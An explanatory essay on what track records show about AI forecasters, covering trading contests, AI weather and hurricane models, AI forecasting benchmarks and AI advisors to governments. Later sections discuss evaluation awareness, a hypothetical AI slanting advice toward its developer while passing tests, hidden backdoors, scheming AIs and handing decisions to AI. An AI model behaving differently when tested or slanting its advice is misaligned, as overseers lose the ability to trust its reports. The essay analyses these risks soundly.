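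A model's training data can't include the outcomes of live trades, but luck can still affect the results. In the Alpha Arena contest in late 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won, gaining about 22%, while four of the others lost money. Over so short a period, the best of six traders with no skill could be expected to show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 6, so the result is almost no evidence of which model an investor should follow.

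### AI weather models: from old data to daily use

Traditional weather models use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines old observations with a physics model. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that Huawei's Pangu-Weather, one of the leading AI models, trained on data from 1979 to 2017. Researchers then tested such models on later years against HRES, the high-resolution physics forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). By 2023, several AI models matched or beat HRES on most standard measures.

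These backtests also had flaws. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that a reanalysis may include observations that arrived too late for a real forecast. Scoring an AI model against the kind of data it learned to reproduce also gives it an unfair advantage over a physics model. Developers have since made versions of the AI models that start from the data forecasters have at the time.

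Daily use provided a stricter test. In February 2025 ECMWF made its AI system, AIFS, part of its regular service. In July it added a version that produces many forecasts at once. It kept running its physics model alongside them, so forecasters can compare the AI and physics forecasts every day on the same weather, and they still have the physics forecast if the AI one fails.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

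The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. One came from Google DeepMind, which trained it on global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records. Every six hours, the centre's forecasters predict each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre compares its own forecasts and those of the models with a careful reconstruction of each storm.

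*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results for 2025. It compares all the forecasts on the same occasions and adjusts models that finish running too late, so that each is judged on what forecasters could have used.

| Average error in a storm's position, 2025 (nautical miles) | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physics model | US physics model |
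|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the US physics model. At three days, the official forecasters would have done better, on average, to copy DeepMind's predicted position. They could consult DeepMind's predictions as well as the others, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done without AI.

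One season contains only a few storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. The Atlantic comparison includes only 59 five-day forecasts, too few for the small differences in that row to mean much. But the lead at three days appeared in both oceans, and it seems to have lasted. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind had predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model and the official forecasts. Those figures are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, which did not publish its official report on 2025 until March 2026.

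Wind speed is harder to predict. In 2025, DeepMind's model and the official forecasters had the same average error three days ahead in the Atlantic, 14.6 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the official error was 10.5 knots and DeepMind's was 12.9. The forecasters were also better than the models at predicting *rapid intensification*, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model became available only partway through the 2025 season, so the comparison is weak evidence about that model.

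FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reports that the centre planned to keep using DeepMind alongside traditional models throughout the 2026 season.

### Weather more extreme than the training data

Average scores include few extreme events, the ones people most need to know about. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on weather that broke the local record for the month set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases for heat alone, counting each point on a global grid separately.

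Most of the AI models beat HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested more directly whether a model can predict something stronger than anything it has learned from. They trained versions of an AI model called FourCastNet with and without storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale, and then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong storms couldn't forecast them accurately, but it did about as well as the others on global weather, so the problem didn't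 show up in its overall score. Versions that lacked strong storms from only one ocean had some success forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

### Missed records and false alarms

Later work has made the result on records less clear. Biegert and colleagues, who include the lead researcher of the first study, point out that scoring forecasts only when a record occurs rewards a model for predicting too many, since a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would never miss it. Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for this by also scoring cases where a model predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But when Biegert's team used a measure that also penalises false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer ranges.

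Their error rates for 2022 imply the following results for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |

HRES missed 263 fewer records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms. HRES is therefore better if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm (878 ÷ 263), and Aurora is better otherwise. A hospital preparing for a deadly heatwave and a power company deciding whether to buy extra electricity could reasonably follow different models. The measure on which AI did best can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, whereas many emergency planners would want misses to count more.

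The AI models in these studies missed records partly because each gives a single forecast, and training that penalises large errors pushes that forecast towards the average of what might happen. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, such a model will predict about 39°C. If the local record is 40°C, it will predict no record, even though there is a 50% chance of one.

Newer AI models avoid this by producing an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. In every region, the AI ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities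 of a record.

A standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble reduced its misses to 9–16%, about as few as the AI's, though it then predicted records too often. The result also depends on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Two widely used reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models led clearly when Wessel's team used one of these, but inconsistently when it used the other. They led again when the team used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which is the most convincing of the three tests. The study covers only temperature in a single year.

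Strong winds remain harder for AI to forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But it tended to underestimate their peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately. The reanalysis it first trained on also makes the strongest winds too weak, and later training on better data didn't fully correct this. These newer results don't overturn Sun's, because the newer models had many strong storms to learn from.

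### Why the two records carried over so differently

Weather researchers also try many models and publish the good ones, so selection could inflate their results too, but it matters much less because they have much more evidence. In Wessel's study, WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the physics ensemble on temperature three days ahead, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. No plausible number of failed attempts could produce that lead by luck. By contrast, an investor's estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio is still typically off by nearly 0.5 after five years, which is as large as the true ratio of many respectable strategies.

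Forecasters also learn quickly when a model stops working. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and a new one comes out every six hours. Traders get results just as often, but daily returns are so noisy that a strategy can stop working years before anyone can be sure it has.

Forecasts don't change the weather, so a hurricane will follow the same path even if every government on the Atlantic coast believes DeepMind's prediction. But if enough traders learn that a share tends to rise on Fridays, they will buy it on Thursday, and the pattern will disappear. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 patterns that researchers had reported in share prices. Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall is an upper estimate of the effect of overfitting,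 and much of the rest probably came from investors who had read the research. A trading rule that was tested honestly on past data can therefore fail because investors start using it.

Keeping the old method in use helped forecasters in two further ways. First, they could follow DeepMind's model on a storm's path and rely more on other sources for the storm's strength, because separate scores showed where each did better. An institution that had replaced everything with the model with the best average score would have lost that choice. Second, forecasters could check whether low errors reflected a good model or an easy season. The hurricane centre runs a very simple model that uses only a storm's current movement and the typical behaviour of past storms. In 2025, this simple model's errors in the eastern Pacific were 5–15% smaller than usual at most forecast ranges, so some of that year's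 record accuracy came from storms that were easier to predict.

Running both systems costs money, and the savings from dropping the physics model would be tempting, since it needs a supercomputer while an AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. But most AI models still start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system has produced, and they were trained on a reanalysis that another such system made. A weather service that shut down its physics model would lose a check on the AI and would have to find another source for the data the AI needs every day.

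## Advisors to governments: forecasts, blame and unanswerable questions

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI advisors could have saved the world from COVID-19. He described advisors that would forecast political and economic events well enough to build a track record like the one DeepMind's model has on hurricanes. He also tried to explain why politicians, who often ignore good advice, would act on the AI's.

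### Shulman's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train an AI to make accurate predictions and score it on questions whose answers it hasn't seen. A model whose training data ends in 2021, for example, can forecast the events of 2022.
2. Rival parties repeat the work. Computer scientists on the left and the right each train a model for accuracy, examine its inner workings to find out what it really believes, and get the same answer.
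3. The answer becomes public, and newspapers print it beside the claims of interested parties.
4. An official who rejects the advice looks much worse to voters if things then go wrong.
5. An official who follows it can point to it afterwards, which gives cover for decisions that are sensible but risky.

When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have feared that reporting the outbreak would damage their careers. Shulman thinks an AI that their superiors trusted would have made it safe to report. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty COVID test and prevented others from testing in the meantime. An AI could have shown the president how this delay threatened his re-election.

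Vaccines are Shulman's best example of political cover. Operation Warp Speed, a US programme, paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Shulman thinks it was worth spending at least ten times more. But officials who feared embarrassment had reason to hold back, because people would blame them more for buying a useless vaccine than praise them for getting a good one early.

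Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public knowledge. He compares AI to science, which gained influence because its results visibly worked, even when powerful groups disliked them. AI advice could have influence without everyone listening to it. Leaders would want advice that helped them stay in power, and if even 5% of voters took AI forecasts seriously, those voters could swing elections.

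He also warns that a regime could train AI to strengthen its citizens' loyalty and end up deceiving its own future leaders. The argument depends on people being able to verify that the AI is honest, which he calls "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin".

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Shulman said in 2024 that language models weren't yet very good at forecasting. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on typical forecasting contest questions, such as who will win an election.

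The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

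*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The result applies only to the ten best AI systems, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every AI.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

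The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how well they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this method compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

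Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. A government could have done about as well on these questions by looking up the price. AI forecasts may still contain information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

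De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the change also fits the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2026, in which AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August.

Even an AI that only equals the best people could be very useful to a government because it is much cheaper and faster. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

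AI may never surpass people at forecasting by as wide a margin as chess engines have at chess. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections, because too much of what happens is unpredictable. If they are right, AI will give governments many more good forecasts, but none much better than those governments could already get.

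### Testing an AI on the past

Nobody will know until 2040 whether the forecasts about colds were accurate, so Shulman also wants to test AI on history, for instance by asking whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics.

Leakage can easily spoil such a test. Suppose researchers ask a model trained in 2025 to predict, as if it were 1 January 2020, whether schools will close that spring. Its training data includes thousands of articles about the closures, and telling it to ignore them doesn't remove what it learned. A model trained only on data up to 2019 avoids this problem, but if it can search the web, it may find a page dated December 2019 with a later headline about lockdowns in the margin.

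The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test set compiled in 2026 contains only settled questions and includes "Will this minister resign before 2030?", the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that several kinds of leakage make such tests hard to trust.

ForecastBench avoids leakage by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, as Epoch AI explains. But researchers then have to wait for the answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

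A deeper problem, according to Shulman, is that there is only one history. If developers train a model on whether there was a recession in 2008, they also teach it something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those are no longer fair tests. Correcting a model on quantum mechanics also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons. Developers can get plenty of practice questions by asking what will happen to each of a million workers next year, since most workers' lives are fairly independent of one another, but they can't do the same for the world economy.

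A small difference in skill takes many questions to detect. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. An advisor who always says 70% will average 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. Because luck also affects the scores, it would take about 340 independent questions for this gap to reach twice its typical random error. A forecasting site can ask that many questions in a year, but there have been far too few modern pandemics to compare advisors this way.

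### What would happen if the government acted

Ministers usually need to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Experts expected it to improve gradually and thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

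Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can be bad advice. Suppose that a government is more likely to close schools when an outbreak is severe:

| Outbreak | Chance | Chance that schools close | Deaths if they stay open | Deaths if they close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 90% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 1,000 | 800 |

If schools close, the outbreak is probably severe, so the correct forecast is 7,280 deaths (0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 800). If they stay open, the outbreak is probably mild, so the correct forecast is 1,900 deaths (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 1,000). A minister who compared these forecasts would keep the schools open, although closing them prevents a fifth of the deaths whether the outbreak is severe or mild.

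The minister could avoid this mistake by asking about severe and mild outbreaks separately. Alexander notes that an AI could do this for ten yes-or-no factors at once by making 1,024 forecasts, far too many for a person. But the result would still be misleading if the AI left out an important factor, and no study has yet measured how well the approach works.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure this with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which isn't possible in real politics. Unlike the Taiwan wargame, this gives them a correct answer to score against, but only for a world that follows the game's rules.

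### Long-range questions and questions of value

Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The forecasters gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, rejected the estimates because the question seemed unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. Alexander admits that this is "a bad look" for someone who expects other people to be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

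Some evidence supports Alexander's view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI over 18 months and found that superforecasters, despite their excellent record on world events, had underestimated its progress more than AI experts had. But a treaty also depends on politics, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, warns that people who have predicted AI technology well have done worse at predicting its politics. It isn't obvious which group's record should count for more here, and the answer could decide whether anyone funds work on the treaty.

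Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. An AI might correctly predict that closing schools for two months would save 500 lives and set a million children back in reading, but parents could still disagree about whether to close them. Shulman replies that moral disputes often include factual mistakes. People who wanted to keep women out of professions, for example, made false predictions about what would happen if women entered them. An accurate AI could help settle the factual part of a dispute, which might leave much less to argue about.

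### When advice changes the outcome

Governments act on forecasts, which can make good advice look wrong. Suppose an AI warns a government about 100 threats and gives each a 40% chance of happening, which would be correct if nobody acted. The government acts on every warning and reduces each chance to 10%, so about ten threats happen instead of 40.

The AI's average Brier score is then 0.18. A critic who had said 10% every time would have scored 0.09 and looked twice as accurate. But if the government had listened to the critic and done nothing, it would have had about 40 disasters instead of ten.

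The AI could give two forecasts for each threat, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't, but only the forecast for the choice the government makes can be checked. If the government acts, it can't check the forecast of what would have happened otherwise, which is the one that persuaded it to act. For minor problems, such as which roads to inspect first, a government could ignore some warnings at random and see what happened, but it couldn't reasonably do that with a pandemic.

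A forecast can also make itself come true. Suppose a trusted AI's forecast of a bank's chance of collapse is made public. A forecast of 5% may keep customers calm and turn out to be right, while a forecast of 90% may lead them all to withdraw their money and also turn out to be right. Training an AI only for accuracy would therefore not favor the forecast that saves the bank.

### Testing the method instead of the answer

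Shulman accepts that many important questions have no answer anyone can look up. He proposes that developers write a short list of rules for good reasoning, find out which rules make an AI more accurate on questions with known answers, and then apply the best ones to harder questions. The list has to be short so that nobody can hide the conclusions they want in it. Developers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the AI failed to deceive them.

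Science has done something similar. Shulman says that only about half the studies in some prestigious journals give the same result when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept studies before the results are known, so researchers can't pick the analysis that gives the most exciting finding. These studies have held up much better when repeated. The journals could tell that this method was more reliable without knowing the right answer to the question in any particular study.

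This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a record on easy questions can teach us nothing about hard ones, but a rule may work on the questions with known answers and fail on the others. For example, it is often sensible to predict that things will take about as long as they did before, and a test on past vaccines would have supported that rule. Yet Shulman himself says that many people relied too much on the slow vaccine trials of the past, and so didn't see how quickly a COVID-19 vaccine could arrive.

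### When the AI suspects a test

Shulman's method also works only if the AI reasons the same way in a test as it does in use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

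Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI would slant its advice to favour the company that made it. The government runs 20 tests. Such an AI would show this bias in 20% of the tests it didn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it recognised.

| Share of tests that a slanted AI would recognise | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that an AI that passed is slanted |
|---|---|---|
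| None | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 96% | 85% | 8.6% |

In the first case, passing the tests is strong evidence that the AI is honest. In the second, the government has learned almost nothing.

The institute's finding doesn't show that Claude was hiding anything. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But testers can't tell from the tests alone whether it does.

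Evaluation awareness is a much smaller problem for forecasting scores, because a model can't predict an election better by detecting that it's being graded. Shulman gives the example of asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its developer. An excellent forecasting record would show that ChatGPT could predict the effects of a new law, but not that it would report them honestly.

### When rival parties get the same answer

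Shulman's second step is partly a response to this. Few voters could check an AI themselves, but they might trust it if their political opponents' AI gave the same answers as their own. He compares this to scientists of many different religions, who all agree that the dinosaurs lived millions of years ago. If conservatives got an unwelcome answer from an AI made by conservatives, they would have more reason to believe it than if it came from their opponents' AI.

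Agreement is good evidence that neither party has tampered with its AI, but weaker evidence that the answer is right. The parties' models would probably learn from much of the same text, so they could share its mistakes. The two AI forecasters that Alexander asked about colds gave similar answers, but both may have relied on the same experts. If two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of the questions. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 20%, and their agreement is no more evidence that an answer is right than one model's answer alone.

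Shulman concedes that rivals may also be unable to check each other's models. Developers can hide a *backdoor* in a model, so that it behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. Early on, a country behind in AI may also lack the skill to build a comparable model, and the leading country may refuse to share its own. He suggests that the country behind could use its own AI to cross-examine the leading country's AI, since checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. This might settle some questions, but he doesn't think it would be as good as each side having a model it fully trusts.

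### Cover for good and bad decisions

The best argument for political cover is that good decisions often turn out badly. Suppose an official can spend $1 billion on a vaccine that has a 30% chance of working and would save $20 billion if it did. Buying it would gain $5 billion on average (0.3 × 20 − 1), but 70% of the time the official will have wasted $1 billion. If a trusted AI had published these figures in advance, voters could judge the official on what anyone knew at the time.

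But the official is just as protected from blame if the AI is wrong. If the vaccine really had a 3% chance of working, buying it would lose $400 million on average. The vaccine would probably fail whether the AI's forecast was good or bad, so voters couldn't judge the forecast from one failure.

Fear of blame can deter officials, like doctors, from disagreeing with an AI even when they are right. A minister might reject an AI's advice because of secret intelligence the AI never saw. If things then went badly, the minister couldn't explain the decision without revealing the secret. Other officials might ask an AI the same question in several ways and publish only the answer they liked. Shulman's proposal partly prevents this, because anyone could question the AI themselves, but they would need to think of the question the official had left out.

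Few people might care what the AI said. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and that people who have AI on their phones still post claims it could correct in a moment. He hopes that years of good forecasts could slowly rebuild trust in expertise. Until then, officials might lose few votes by ignoring an AI and get little protection from blame by following its advice.

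### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

An official who always follows an AI's advice has in effect let it make the decisions. People who debate how far this should go distinguish handing over trust from handing over decisions. A government hands over trust when it puts an AI in a position where the AI could choose to do serious harm. It hands over decisions when the AI determines what happens, even if a person still signs the documents.

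A government might trust AI to run its computer networks but let ministers make all the policy, so that it hands over few decisions. Another might keep its AI on an isolated computer but approve every budget it drafted. Distinguishing trust from decision-making is useful because both governments could truthfully say that "a human makes the final decision", yet that statement would obscure a different danger in each country. Critics reply that the line is blurry, since people also depend on colleagues who could ruin them and seldom call this a handover.

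Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) that the downsides of refusing to defer will grow as AI improves. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with AI development. If rivals let AI do their research and planning at many times human speed, a company or country that insists on checking everything will fall behind, and may lose the chance to prevent a disaster caused by someone else.

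Greenblatt would prefer to gain more time for safety work and thinks that deferring to AIs in a rush "poses huge risks". If there is no time, Greenblatt thinks people should defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to keep safe. These AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if they were good enough to make their successors safer and wiser. People would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the world.

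The main difficulty is knowing whether the first AIs are good enough. Greenblatt wants them to make wise decisions where feedback is poor or absent, but nobody can build a convincing track record under those conditions. He also mostly assumes that other work has dealt with AIs that scheme against people or behave differently in tests. If that work fails, the plan could give a dangerous system control over the design of its successors.

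*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further and argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, but it doesn't represent Forethought's position. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle rapid technological change. It also argues that voters already hand power to elected representatives, so handing it to wiser AIs could be a further step.

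This handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, had stable preferences and could still change their minds for good reasons. The AIs would first have to succeed at less important work, such as running a company, and then advise people on important decisions before making such decisions themselves.

The comparison with democracy leaves out that voters can remove their representatives but might be unable to take power back from AIs that ran the legal system. Success in running a company would also be weak evidence of moral wisdom. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best people, but philosophers disagree about many of the questions the AIs would have to answer. Herrmann and colleagues' work on delegation suggests that handing over every decision takes far more trust than handing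 over a few.

### An advisor that leaves the decision to people

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a more limited role, in which AI helps people decide well but leaves the choice to them. It describes the advice an AI should ideally give in several situations and compares this with the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In one case, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after staff find signs that a new model may be deceptive. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The AI systems mostly gave detailed strategic advice. Forethought's author wanted them first to question whether pausing and continuing were the only options, and whether the rumours were true. The author also wanted them to suggest involving the board and to warn that people tend to overrate their own company's safety.

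In another, a US senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The ideal AI answers the question, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that wouldn't win many votes but could matter enormously. It doesn't pretend that the bill meets the senator's criteria. If the aide isn't interested, the AI goes back to helping with the other bills.

Advice like this could make people think harder about the decisions where blind deference would do the most damage. But an AI that chooses which concerns to raise still influences the decision. If millions of officials use the same model, they may all hear about the same neglected issue and miss the same others. Forethought's author also worries that the AI could seem preachy or annoying, and calls the proposal very tentative, having spent only a couple of days on it. Testing whether this kind of advice improves people's decisions would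 be fairly easy, at least on questions with known answers.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument about handing decisions to AI became much more public on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

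Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

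The best reason to keep people in charge is that they can correct mistakes an AI doesn't recognise. They can do this only if they have the time and knowledge to notice those mistakes. A president who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day without reading them is in charge in name only, and a promise to keep people in control doesn't rule this out.

Under Amodei's distinction, people can safely give an AI some life-critical jobs without letting it run the country. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and will soon notice if the car goes somewhere else. But many tasks together can amount to governing. Deciding whether one family qualifies for housing is a task, but an AI that decides for every family in the country is largely setting housing policy.
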